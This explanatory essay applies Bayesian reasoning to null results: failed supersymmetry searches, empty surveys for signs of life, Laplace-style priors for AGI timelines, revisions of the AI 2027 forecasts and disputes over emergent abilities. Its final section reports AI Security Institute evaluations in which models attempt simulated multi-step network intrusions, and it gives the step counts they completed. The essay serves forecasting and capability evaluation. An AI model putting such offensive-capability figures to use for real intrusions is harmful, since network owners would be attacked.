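Supersymmetry is the hypothesis that every known particle has a partner whose spin, a built-in property similar to rotation, differs by half a unit. If the symmetry were exact, each partner would have the same mass as its particle, and experimenters would have found the electron's partner long ago. Supporters therefore assume that the symmetry is imperfect and the partners are heavier. The theory does not fix the partners' masses, which Dawid and Wells note could in principle be anywhere up to about 10¹⁸ GeV, far beyond the reach of any accelerator.

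A discovery seemed likely because of an auxiliary assumption called naturalness. In a supersymmetric theory, the mass of the Z boson, a known particle of about 91 GeV, depends on the difference between the squares of other masses, which are typically about as large as the partners' masses. If the partners were far heavier than the Z, two very large numbers would have to cancel almost exactly to leave a small one. Many physicists considered this implausible and so expected partners not much heavier than the Z. A smaller group rejected this argument because nobody knows what determines these numbers, so for them d had always been low.

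By 1999 neither LEP, a collider near Geneva, nor the Tevatron, near Chicago, had produced any partners. Strumia (1999), in *Naturalness of supersymmetric models*, calculated how surprising this was for minimal supergravity, a much-studied version of the theory. He repeatedly drew random values for the ratios between the version's adjustable quantities, set the overall scale so that the Z boson had its measured mass, and calculated the masses of all the partners. Existing experiments would have missed every partner in only about 5% of the draws, and drawing the values in a different way gave the same figure. The most typical mass for the chargino, one of the partners, was around 30 GeV, which LEP could easily have reached.

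So if this version was true, there was a 5% chance of finding nothing by then, and d was 95%. Strumia warned readers not to take the 5% for the chance that the theory was true. To get that, a person also needs a prior. Suppose that the rival theory made it certain that nobody would find partners, so that f is 0:

- With a prior of 50%, the theory is true in 500 of 1,000 cases, and in 25 of those nobody finds anything. Nobody finds anything in the other 500 cases either. The theory is then true in 25 of 525 cases, or about 5%.
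- With a prior of 90%, it is true in 900 cases, and nobody finds anything in 45 of them. Adding the 100 cases in which it is false gives 45 out of 145, or about 31%.

The first answer is close to Strumia's 5% only because the prior was 50%. Someone who was completely certain of the theory beforehand would still be certain, and would conclude that the truth lies in the small range of possibilities not yet ruled out.

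Strumia thought the null result could mean that supersymmetry does not exist at these energies, that the usual versions lack some ingredient, or that a numerical accident made the partners unusually heavy. He added that once someone accepts one such accident, it is no longer extremely unlikely that a larger one has put some of the partners beyond the reach of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the more powerful machine CERN was then planning for LEP's tunnel. His calculation covered one representative model, so it supported much weaker conclusions about supersymmetry in general.

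### What the collider's null results were worth

Theoretical arguments and fits to earlier data suggested that the partner particles predicted by supersymmetry had masses of around 1,000 GeV or less. The first runs of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) should have been able to produce particles of that mass. The LHC found the Higgs boson in 2012 but has found no partner particles.

In *Should we still believe in constrained supersymmetry?*, Balázs, Buckley and colleagues (2012) measured how far the evidence had shifted the odds between a constrained version of supersymmetry, in which a few numbers fix all the partners' masses, and the Standard Model, the established theory of particles, with a simple dark matter candidate added. For the constrained version, they considered only main mass parameters below 2,000 GeV. They began with what physicists knew before LEP's search for the Higgs boson,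 then added later results in sequence. The ranges in the table come from two priors for the supersymmetric theory's adjustable quantities.

| Evidence added | Factor by which the odds fell |
|---|---|
| LEP finds no light Higgs boson; a dark matter search finds nothing | 15 to 19 |
| LHC finds no partners in its 2011 data | 2 |
| LHC sees early signs of a Higgs boson near 125 GeV | 5 to 6 |
| All of these together | 185 to 197 |

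The LHC's search for the partners themselves only halved the odds. One reason is that the cases that survived LEP's results tended to have heavier partners, and the early LHC data could test only the lightest of these. Balázs and colleagues point out that how much a result counts depends on what people already know. An experiment that rules out only what an earlier one has already ruled out adds nothing, although it would have counted for a good deal if it had come first.

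The total also depended on a disputed measurement of the magnetism of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron. If the theory was true, the result seemed to require light partner particles, which made it more surprising that nobody found them. Without that measurement, the odds fell by a factor of only about 8 or 26, depending on the prior.

Balázs and colleagues imagine someone who favoured the constrained version over the Standard Model by 50 to 1. After a 200-fold fall in those odds, she would favour the Standard Model by 4 to 1, and her confidence in the constrained version would have dropped from 98% to 20%.

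Dawid and Wells reached a much milder conclusion about a much broader hypothesis. Their "low energy supersymmetry" includes split supersymmetry, in which many of the partners are too heavy for the LHC. They gave the split and ordinary kinds equal weight beforehand, so they put the chance that LEP and the LHC would find nothing at 0.5. They then followed the beliefs of four imaginary physicists, who differ in how confident they are that scientists have already thought of the right explanation and in how seriously they take naturalness.

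| Imaginary physicist | Belief before LEP's later runs and the LHC | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 82% | 61% |
| Neutral | 69% | 54% |
| Neutral, but doubtful about naturalness | 63% | 54% |
| Pessimist | 22% | 19% |

Beliefs started so high mainly because of grand unification. The strengths of the three forces, extrapolated to high energies, meet much more neatly if supersymmetry is included. The pessimist's belief hardly moves because Dawid and Wells also count the mass of the Higgs boson in the theory's favour, which nearly offsets the failure to find the partner particles. They give a mass below 150 GeV a probability of 0.9 with supersymmetry and 0.3 in the plain Standard Model.

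The Higgs boson counts against supersymmetry in one study and for it in the other. Both can be right, because the same measurement can support a general theory and count heavily against a specific version of it. Supersymmetry in general implies a fairly light Higgs boson, and the measured mass of 125 GeV is fairly light. In the constrained version, however, only a small share of the possible cases gives a mass near 125 GeV and also fits the earlier data.

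The figure of 0.5 for finding nothing is open to question. Dawid and Wells report that from the late 1980s a considerable share of physicists thought colliders of sufficient energy would probably find the partners. Leaving aside the Higgs boson and all other evidence, the failure to find partners would lower the neutral physicist's belief from 69% to 53% if she had put d at 0.5, and to 18% if she had put it at 0.9. Physicists who were very confident of a discovery at the LHC should therefore have changed their minds by more than the table suggests.

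### Retreating to a more general theory

In their review *The LHC has ruled out Supersymmetry – really?*, Constantin, Kraml and Mahmoudi (2025) argue that the Large Hadron Collider has not ruled out the theory. The published limits reach about 2,400 GeV for gluinos, the partners of the particles that carry the strong force, and about 1,300 GeV for the partners of the top quark. But experimenters usually derive such limits by assuming that only two or three new particles exist and that they decay in simple ways. In a more flexible version of the theory, with 19 adjustable quantities, the signal can spread over many kinds of decay and may be too weak in each for any single search to detect. Gluinos of 1,000 GeV and top partners of 400 GeV are still possible in that version. Constantin and colleagues also see possible hints of light partners in small excesses in the current data. They add that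 the partners might be so heavy that no collider now feasible could exclude supersymmetry altogether.

Supersymmetry has not been refuted, since some cases of it survive, but their survival doesn't establish how much belief the theory still deserves. Constantin and colleagues caution against interpreting one of their own plots of surviving cases statistically.

When a specific version of a theory fails, scientists can reasonably fall back on the general theory, which is always at least as probable as any of its versions. But the general theory becomes less probable too, just as the claim that an AI will someday do something loses support when a deadline passes without it happening. Suppose a physicist gives 50% to supersymmetry with light partner particles, 10% to supersymmetry with heavy ones, and 40% to no supersymmetry. Ruling out the light partners should lower her confidence in supersymmetry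 from 60% to 20% (10 out of the remaining 50). If she still reports 60%, she has moved belief from light partners to heavy ones without any evidence for the heavy ones. The same arithmetic applies to a forecaster who expected a dangerous capability from one kind of AI system, did not see it, and now says only that some kind of system will have it.

A theory can also lose some of its supporting arguments in a retreat. Naturalness was one of the main reasons for expecting supersymmetry, but it gives no reason to expect very heavy partners, so Dawid and Wells drop the argument from their later calculation. Constantin and colleagues explain that if all the partners are extremely heavy, supersymmetry also no longer explains dark matter or makes the strengths of the three forces meet as neatly.

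Craig (2013), in *The State of Supersymmetry after Run I of the LHC*, defended the general theory by blaming two auxiliary assumptions, naturalness and parsimony (the preference for the simplest version). He acknowledged that physicists had repeatedly loosened the standard for naturalness, which they measure by how sensitive the mass of the Z boson is to the theory's basic quantities. If a 1% change in one of these quantities changes the mass by 10%, the sensitivity is 10. Physicists at first accepted values of about 10, then let the limit rise towards 100, and by 2013 many called 1,000 reasonable. Each increase allowed heavier partner particles and so lowered the chance that a given experiment would find one.

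Craig did, however, write before the LHC restarted that if it ran at a collision energy of 13,000 GeV and still showed no sign of new physics within a few years, even convoluted models with partners near the mass of the Z would be "strongly disfavored". The LHC restarted at that energy in 2015, and ten years later Constantin and colleagues had no discovery to report. By Craig's standard, that is strong evidence against partners within easy reach of the LHC, though he exempted much heavier ones. His standard deserves more trust than a judgement made afterwards because he set it before he knew the result.

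Rovelli (2021) takes a harder line in *Considerations on Quantum Gravity Phenomenology*, arguing that the LHC's failure to find partner particles strongly disconfirms supersymmetric theories, including string theory, a candidate for a quantum theory of gravity. He reasons that finding the particles would have confirmed these theories, so not finding them must count against them. He agrees that failed predictions rarely kill a theory, since theorists are good at adjusting it, but he thinks theories gain and lose credibility gradually. Rovelli works on loop quantum gravity, a rival of string theory, and calls the result a victory for programmes that never relied on supersymmetry at these energies.

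His argument correctly treats the absence as evidence against the theory but does not establish how strong that evidence is. Finding something can be strong evidence for a theory even when not finding it is only weak evidence against it, as with fossils of intermediate species. "Strong" is fair for the constrained version of supersymmetry that Balázs and colleagues studied. It is harder to justify for string theory, which requires supersymmetry but, according to Dawid and Wells, does not seem to favour partner particles light enough for the LHC to detect. Many string theorists did expect such partners, and their confidence should fall. But if that expectation came from naturalness rather than string theory, the absence should count mostly against naturalness.

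### Searches for life that find nothing

False signs, which were a nuisance in the search for Vulcan, are a central problem in the search for life on planets around other stars. Astronomers plan to look for biosignatures, which are gases or other signs that living things produce, but non-living processes can produce many of the same signs. Researchers have already described at least three ways a planet could build up oxygen without life, and there may be others that nobody has thought of. *The Catastrophic Consequences of Agnosticism for Life Searches and a Possible Workaround* (Kipping, 2026) works out what a survey could establish if the rate of such false signs is completely unknown. Its main example is the proposed Habitable Worlds Observatory, a space telescope that would examine about 25 planets.

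Kipping defines strong evidence of life as a likelihood ratio above 10. Even if all 25 planets showed the sign, the result would not meet that standard, because a false-sign rate near 100% would explain it just as well as life on every planet. If every rate of life and every rate of false signs from 0 to 100% is equally likely beforehand, astronomers would need 12,366 planets, all showing the sign, and other reasonable priors raise that number to trillions.

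A survey in which no planet shows the sign avoids this problem. The probability of that result is the probability that life produces no signs on any of the planets, multiplied by the probability that there are no false signs. The second factor is the same whether or not any of the planets has life, so it cancels out of the likelihood ratio, and astronomers do not need to know it.

If life produces the sign on a fraction p of planets, and we ignore false signs, the chance that none of 25 planets shows it is (1 − p)²⁵. Averaged over all values of p from 0 to 1, this is 1/26. If life never produces the sign on these planets, the chance is 1. An empty survey therefore multiplies the odds that life never produces the sign on these planets by 26.

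This figure depends heavily on the prior for p. If all values are equally likely, nine empty planets are enough for strong evidence of absence. A common alternative that gives more weight to values near 0 and 1 requires 32, and a prior Kipping designed to make every possible number of positive results equally likely requires 99. A survey of 25 planets would pass the threshold only with the first prior.

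The unknown rate of false signs matters again once a few planets show possible signs of life. If all rates are equally likely, one positive result among 25 lowers the ratio in favour of absence from 26 to about 13, and a second lowers it to about 8, below Kipping's threshold. Astronomers could not tell whether the two signs were false. Kipping suggests comparing two groups of planets that have the same rate of false signs but differ in how common life is. With 12 planets in each group, 40 of the 169 possible outcomes would be strong evidence of life. He concedes that such groups may be hard to find, since whatever makes life more common on some planets may also change their chemistry.

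Kipping assumes a telescope that never misses a sign of life. *What if we find nothing?* (2025) starts from a similar ideal case and then allows for missed signs and unrepresentative samples of planets. Missed signs make an empty survey weaker evidence. If the telescope missed half of the signs and all values of p were equally likely, the ratio for 25 empty planets would be 13 instead of 26. Some inhabited planets may also never produce the sign astronomers are looking for, and even a perfect telescope would miss the life on them.

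## Does absence today count against a forecast about a later date?

Most capability forecasts are about something nobody has built yet, whereas Vulcan, the neutrino and the supersymmetric partners would already have existed if the theories that predicted them were right. Even a perfect search in 2026 will not find a capability that is going to arrive in 2035. For a capability that everyone would notice immediately, the detection probability d is the share of the forecast's probability that falls before today.

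Suppose three people forecast the same capability, and the only alternative to each forecast is that the capability never arrives. Each forecast starts with a 50% chance of being true, and there are no false signs. Three years then pass without the capability.

- One forecaster gave a 90% chance of arrival within three years. The empty years rule out 45 of her 50 cases. The other 5 stand against 50 in which the capability never arrives, so belief in her forecast falls to 5 in 55, or about 9%.
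- Another was certain of arrival within ten years, with each year equally likely. He loses 15 cases, and belief in his forecast falls to 35 in 85, or about 41%.
- The last expected nothing for fifteen years. She loses no cases, and belief in her forecast stays at 50%.

Each year without the capability makes the ten-year forecast less likely to be true. Its probability falls to 9% after nine such years, and after ten the forecast is false. Yet for most of that time, the chance that the capability arrives in the coming year rises. It is 5 in 100 for the first year and 5 in 85, or nearly 6%, after three years without the capability. Someone deciding how to prepare for next year needs to know the chance for that year.

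El Louadi complained in November 2025 that nobody had observed recursive self-improvement. That is weak evidence against *AI 2027*, because the scenario has AI going from automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, so d for those events was close to zero when he wrote. His observation would have counted against someone who expected them by 2025.

### Laplace's rule and its faults

Many people with no timetable in mind still want to know how much a long run of failures should lower their expectations. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson worked this out for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagined a person who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research is usually said to have begun. Each year she learns only how much effort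 went into the field and that nobody has built AGI. Davidson asked what she should believe at the start of 2021.

Davidson began with a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen on each of the last N days. Laplace assumed that the sun rises each day with some fixed but unknown probability, and that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand. The answer is then (N + 1)/(N + 2), which is the share of days with a sunrise if we add two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without.

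For AGI, each year is a trial, and by the end of 2020 there had been 64 failures. Laplace's rule gives a chance of 1/66 for 2021, then 1/67 for 2022 if 2021 also fails, and so on. The chance of failing every year through 2036 is

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 ≈ 80%

which leaves a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

Davidson thought this was too high, because the same rule implies a 50% chance of success in the first year of research and 91% in the first ten, and ambitious research projects rarely go that well. The result also depends on an arbitrary choice of trial length. Using months instead of years raises the ten-year figure to 99%. In *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, his shorter account, he compares the rule to guessing that a building which has stood for a month will stand for about another month. That guess ignores our knowledge that buildings usually last for years, and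 the rule similarly ignores what we know about how long hard research takes.

### The first-trial probability

Davidson kept the idea of a fixed but unknown chance per trial and made four of Laplace's choices adjustable. The user decides what counts as a trial and when to start counting. She also sets the first-trial probability (ftp), which is the chance of success assigned to the first trial before any failures are counted, and a number of "virtual successes", v, which controls how fast failures lower that chance. After n failures, the rule is:

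P(next trial succeeds) = v / (v/ftp + n)

With no failures, this equals the first-trial probability. With v = 1 and ftp = 1/2, it becomes 1/(2 + n), which is Laplace's rule. If the first-trial probability is 1/100, it takes 100 failures to halve the chance to 1/200 when v = 1, but only 50 when v = 1/2. Davidson favoured values of v between 1/2 and 1, and found that his results varied little within that range. Statisticians call the resulting distribution of waiting times beta-geometric, because a beta distribution describes the uncertainty about p and, for any given p, the wait for a first success follows a geometric distribution.

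The first-trial probability matters far more, and Davidson chose it by comparing AGI with other cases. He gave most weight to ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He thought such an effort should be given at least a 5% chance of success in its first 50 years, which requires a first-trial probability of about 1/1000 or more. AGI would also transform work and society, and he counted only two earlier developments of that kind, the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions. Their rarity suggested a probability of at most 1/100. He settled on about 1/300 and stressed that others could reasonably choose differently.

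With a first-trial probability (ftp) of 1/300 and one virtual success (v = 1), the chance of success in 2021 is 1/364. The chance of failing every year through 2036 is 363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379, which equals 363/379, so the chance of AGI by then is about 4%. The table applies the rule to other first-trial probabilities, also with one virtual success.

| First-trial probability | Chance of AGI by 2020, judged in 1956 | Chance in the first 16 years, judged in 1956 | Chance in the 16 years to 2036, after 64 failures |
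|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 98% | 94% | 20% |
| 1/100 | 39% | 14% | 9% |
| 1/300 | 18% | 5.1% | 4.2% |
| 1/1000 | 6% | 1.6% | 1.5% |

Here the detection probability d is the chance a forecaster initially gave to AGI arriving by 2020. For someone who started at 1/300, d was 18%, so 64 years of failure lowered her 16-year estimate by less than one percentage point. Someone who started with Laplace's rule had to give up most of her optimism but still ended up with the highest estimate.

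Davidson concluded that the failure to build AGI so far was "not strong evidence" for a low chance of building it by 2036. In his framework, that failure tends to keep the estimate below 15% but cannot justify one much below 5%. Anyone with a lower estimate must either have thought before research began that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years, or be relying on evidence the framework leaves out, such as how far existing systems fall short of AGI.

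Repeated failure to develop AGI only slightly raises the probability that AGI is impossible. Suppose someone in 1956 gives that view a 10% probability and otherwise uses a first-trial probability of 1/300. After 64 failures, the probability that AGI is impossible rises to about 12%. The same failures count heavily against Laplace's starting point. If that person had given equal weight to Laplace's rule and the rule with 1/300, the weight on Laplace's rule would have fallen from 50% to about 2%. Davidson combined many versions of his rule in this way, reducing the weight of those that had made AGI by 2020 likely. His overall estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 was 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%.

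### Counting by computing power

The count of 64 failures gives 1960 the same weight as 2020, even though few people worked on AI in 1960 and computers were weak. Davidson also tried counting trials by research effort. He assumed that the number of researchers in a typical field grows by 4% a year, and counted each 4% of growth as one trial. The number of AI researchers was growing by about 11% a year, or nearly three trials a year, which raised his estimate for 2036 to 8%.

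To define trials by computing power, Davidson used an OpenAI analysis of image classification, which suggested that 5% more computation helps about as much as 1% more researchers. Each 20% increase in the computation used for the largest AI systems then counts as a trial. He expected the price of computation to fall a hundredfold by 2036, which alone would allow about 25 trials, compared with 16 if each calendar year counts as one. Every tenfold rise in spending would add another 12 or 13. More trials mean more chances of success, so his central estimate rose to 15%.

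Part of that increase came from the start date. Davidson gave half the weight in this calculation to a version that starts counting only when developers could afford enough computing power to run a human brain. If AGI needs that much, nobody could have built it in the 1960s, so the failures of that decade are no evidence about what happens afterwards. The forecast then depends less on the date than on how strong the systems are.

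### Are the years independent trials?

An obvious objection is that each year's research builds on the last, so the chance of success should change as the field advances, whereas it stays the same in repeated throws of a die. If AGI requires several discoveries in a particular order, success in the first few years may be practically impossible.

Davidson agreed that his assumption was unrealistic but denied that his results depended on it. The rule amounts to a probability distribution over the total effort AGI will require, which a person can adopt without believing in trials. He also built models in which researchers must complete a series of steps. In these, the chance of success per trial starts very low, rises to a peak and slowly declines. When he set these models and his original one to give the same probability of success within a century, their chances per trial were within a factor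 of two of each other after a few decades. They are close because neither kind of model contains information about how many steps remain, so there might be only one.

This is a good defence for the person in isolation, though a factor of two is the difference between 4% and 8%, and Davidson himself said the argument was not conclusive. It does not help someone who can see what AI systems can do, because she has some idea of how many steps remain, and that can matter much more than the number of years that have passed. In 2021 Davidson expected this kind of evidence to lower the near-term figures, since the best systems were so far from AGI.

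Davidson's figures reflect what seemed reasonable to him on the evidence up to the end of 2020, and a count of years without AGI captures little of what has happened since. Under the rule with 1/300, five more years without AGI, from 2021 to 2025, would lower the chance of AGI in the following 16 years only from 4.22% to 4.17%. Forecasters who were watching the AI systems themselves changed their forecasts by decades. A later model by Davidson, which accounts for AI speeding up its own development, originally predicted AGI in 2040. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he had assumed, and with current data his model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

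### How the AI 2027 dates moved

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues set *AI 2027* (2025) in the year they thought most likely. In a note added that November, they explained that their medians were somewhat later. The most likely year can come before the median because the smaller chances of the many later years add up.

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the median dates that Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland have given for AGI over the years. They now define AGI as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Some of the early dates are reconstructed from other statements.

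| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Several newspapers reported the later dates as a retreat. The group objected that the newspapers had compared the old most likely year with the new medians, which made the delay look longer than it was.

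Only a small part of the delay in the forecast came from observing less progress than expected. At the end of 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its forecasting model. With Lifland's settings, the new model put a "superhuman coder", an AI far more productive than a company's best programmers, five years later than one version of the old model had. About two of those years came from expecting AI to help less with AI research before coding is fully automated. The old model did not account for software improvements getting harder to find, and it had a bug. Another two came from slower projected growth in computing power and staff, and from recognising that researchers need computing power to run experiments. The last year came from revised estimates, including 0.6 years from a measured trend that had been slower than expected.

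That trend comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of the coding tasks it can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the tasks take people. In early 2026 the same measurements helped move the forecasts earlier. New models kept to the fast trend that had begun in 2024, and AI Futures reports that Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. One of those models, Claude Opus 4.6, also impressed him so much that he lowered the horizon he thought necessary for automating coding from three years of human work to one. The coding tool Claude Code had also reached annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release. Both men moved their median forecasts for AGI about a year and a half earlier.

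FutureSearch, a more sceptical forecasting company that had contributed to the original AI 2027 forecasts, reacted to many of the same events but changed its forecast less. In the company's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), its forecaster moved the expected arrival of superhuman coders from 2032 to 2031. He cited the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview and the conflict between Anthropic and the US government, both of which resembled parts of the AI 2027 scenario, but he still expected research bottlenecks and government friction to slow progress.

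The forecast dates have since moved earlier again. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) responds to METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the speed-up due to AI. If that is right, AI is accelerating research five months ahead of the scenario's schedule. All the forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. Three months earlier Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

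### Honest postponement

A forecaster who spreads her probability over several years has to move her median later when the early years pass without the capability, although forecasters whose dates pass are often accused of moving the goalposts. Under the ten-year forecast, the median is five years after the start. Once three years have passed without the capability, the remaining seven are equally likely, and the median is six and a half years after the start.

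Under Davidson's rule, each year without success moves the median date two years later, because each failure makes it more likely that the task is very hard. A first-trial probability of 1/300 in 1956 gives a median date of 2255, and after 64 failures the median is 2383. A forecast may also become less certain as it moves later. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project explained that if its dates moved later, it might become less confident because its uncertainty would spread over more years.

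A forecaster can honestly postpone a predicted date if she also accepts that she should be less confident in her forecast. Suppose she gives a capability a 90% chance of arriving within three years, sees nothing, and then gives it a 90% chance of arriving within the next three. The two predictions are consistent if she meant this from the start, but her original forecast then implied a 99% chance of arrival within six years. If six years pass without the capability, even odds between her forecast and the rival view that it will never arrive become 1 to 100 against her. She protects her forecast from failure if she presents the second deadline as a new prediction and resets the odds to even.

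It also helps if the forecaster has said beforehand what would change her mind. In December 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that he would expect AGI sooner if benchmark trends kept up their pace or if AI revenue at least quadrupled in 2026, and later if revenue only doubled. The time-horizon trend did keep up its pace, and in April he moved his date earlier, as he had said he would. Interim predictions also let people test a forecast before its main deadline. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) checked those in the AI 2027 scenario and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted speed.

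Kokotajlo's December forecast was inconsistent with his own beliefs in one respect. He mentioned private information that pointed towards earlier dates and wrote that he expected his next revision to go that way, but he left his median unchanged. Under Yudkowsky's rule about expected evidence, he should have moved it at once, unless a small chance of a large move towards later dates balanced the expected move towards earlier ones, and he described no such chance.

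His longer record also gives critics some reason for suspicion. His median for AGI was about four and a half years away in December 2022 and nearly five years away in January 2026, so the date receded slightly faster than time passed. But his median had moved about four decades earlier between 2018 and 2022, and it moved earlier again in 2026. Someone only protecting a prediction would have had no reason to bring the date closer and make the prediction easier to refute.

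Changing the conditions of a forecast can protect it from being proved wrong as effectively as changing the date. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project announced that its future forecasts would assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, and admitted that it had previously been unclear about this. The condition is reasonable, because a law that slows AI down is little evidence of how hard the technology is. But if governments or companies do slow development, the deadline could pass without testing the forecast, and people may disagree about whether the slowdown was large enough to count.

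Vague terms cause a similar problem. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* criticises Anthropic for predicting powerful AI without defining it precisely or saying what should happen along the way. Its author had to define powerful AI more exactly before he could estimate the prediction's probability, which he put at about 6%. If early 2027 passes without powerful AI by that definition, he will have little to revise compared with someone who gave it 90%.

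The November forecast for a superhuman AI researcher is more vulnerable to this kind of evidence. If 2027 ends without one and nobody has deliberately slowed development, something the forecasters considered more than 50% likely will not have happened. The odds of their view relative to a rival view that expected it only after 2027 should then fall by more than half, whatever new date they choose.

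## Does absence in weaker systems count against a forecast about stronger ones?

Many capability forecasts predict what a model of a given strength will be able to do, rather than when such a model will exist. A forecaster might expect a model trained with ten times today's computing power to break into a company's network unaided, and a critic might answer that today's models fail at this every time. How much those failures count against the forecast depends on how the success rate on the whole task rises as a model's underlying skills improve.

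If a model gets each step of a 20-step task right 70% of the time, and every step must succeed, it completes the task with probability 0.7²⁰, or 0.08%. The table shows how this probability changes as per-step reliability improves.

| Reliability per step | Success on the whole task | Chance that 100 attempts all fail | Average steps completed before the first mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.08% | 92% | 2.3 |
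| 80% | 1.2% | 31% | 4.0 |
| 90% | 12% | under 0.001% | 7.9 |
| 98% | 67% | practically zero | 16.3 |

If a tester gives the 70% model 100 attempts, it will most likely fail every time. An older model that got 60% of steps right would have failed every time too, so the tester might conclude that nothing had changed, although the newer model makes a quarter fewer mistakes.

Suppose one forecaster expects later models to reach 98% and another thinks progress has stopped at 70%. They agree about today's model, so both assign a 92% probability to its 100 failures. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, so the failures favour neither forecaster. A harsher critic might think the model has none of the required skill and be certain that it will fail. The failures would then lower the first forecaster's odds relative to the critic's, but only to 92% of their previous value.

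The example is too strict in one respect, because a model that notices a mistake can often go back and correct it.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They argued that extrapolating from the smaller models' scores could not have predicted such an ability. One example was a test of short arithmetic problems, such as adding three-digit numbers. The scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 models stayed close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training computation, then rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² arithmetic operations.

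Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, is a useful example for judging forecasts. The largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing when shown a single example. Its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM, trained with about eight times as much computation, later beat chance without the architectural changes that GPT-3's developers had proposed. GPT-3's failure was therefore not evidence of a fixed limit on that kind of model.

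Training techniques can also fail in small models and work in larger ones. Training models to follow written instructions made those with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks but helped much larger ones. A researcher who tried it only on the small models would have dropped it. However, another team soon got it to work in smaller models of a different type.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the sudden jumps come from how researchers score the tests. An addition problem normally earns credit only if every digit is right. If the chance of getting each digit right rises steadily, the chance of getting them all right stays near zero for a long time and then climbs quickly, as in the 20-step task. Quanta Magazine reports that when the three researchers changed the scoring, models got more and more of the digits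 right as they grew, with no sudden jump. Schaeffer told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric".

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts the mechanism in its simplest form. Let a model of size s have a hidden score that grows gradually:

z = a log s + b

If a system passes the test only when z exceeds a threshold τ, the result jumps from 0 to 1 at τ even though z changes continuously.

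A capability is easier to predict if someone measures an underlying score that improves smoothly, but the capability can still arrive abruptly. An attacker who completes 19 of 20 steps has not broken in, so the all-or-nothing score may be the one that matters to the victim.

Scoring does not explain every jump. Wei and colleagues had already noted that abilities appear abruptly on multiple-choice tests, where no answer is partly correct. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) measured performance on two such tests, MMLU and C-Eval, by the probability a model assigned to the correct answer instead of by counting right and wrong choices. This finer measure also began to improve only once the model's loss, its average error at predicting text during training, had fallen below a certain level.

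*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, argues that jumps remain in tasks such as modular arithmetic and French-to-English translation. It also questions how Schaeffer and colleagues decided what counts as a jump. Their measure divides the total gain across a series of models by the median gain from one model to the next. If four models score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the total gain is 85 points and the median gain is 10, so the measure is 8.5. That is below the threshold for emergence, even though the last model scored 70 points higher than the third.

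*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared small models that differed only in their random seed, which sets a model's starting state and other chance elements of training. When tested on adding longer numbers, the models fell into two clusters, one that did well and one that did poorly. The clusters remained when performance was scored on a continuous measure, the model's largest error on any single piece of the answer. Two training runs of the same size and design can therefore produce one model with an ability and one without it. If that also happens in the largest models, one model's failure is imperfect evidence even about another model of the same size and design, and weaker evidence about a successor.

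*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey from October, still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. Both sides' findings imply that a weaker system's score of zero on a whole task is weak evidence against a forecast about stronger systems, but the two sides disagree about how much warning a better measurement would give.

### Looking beneath a zero score

One way to get that warning is to give credit for partial progress. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated attack on a corporate network called The Last Ones, with 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which it estimates would take a human 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that no model had finished the attack before Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which did so in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average,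 and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. If AISI had counted only finished attacks, it would have seen the success rate rise from 0% to 30% without seeing that Opus 4.6 already completed half the steps on average.

Such averages do not translate directly into a chance of finishing. If the 32 steps were equally hard and each run ended at the first mistake, an average of 16 would mean about 95% reliability per step, and 22% of runs would finish. The chance that none of ten runs finished would then be only about 9%. But some steps may be much harder than the rest. AISI also limited how much text a run could process, and Mythos Preview's results were still improving as the allowance approached that limit.

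One hard step can hide a model's skill at later steps. AISI initially reported that Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, another of its simulations, which focuses on industrial control systems. But the model had got stuck in the ordinary office-network part, so the failure revealed little about its skill with industrial systems. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that the version Anthropic gave to its partners in April completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

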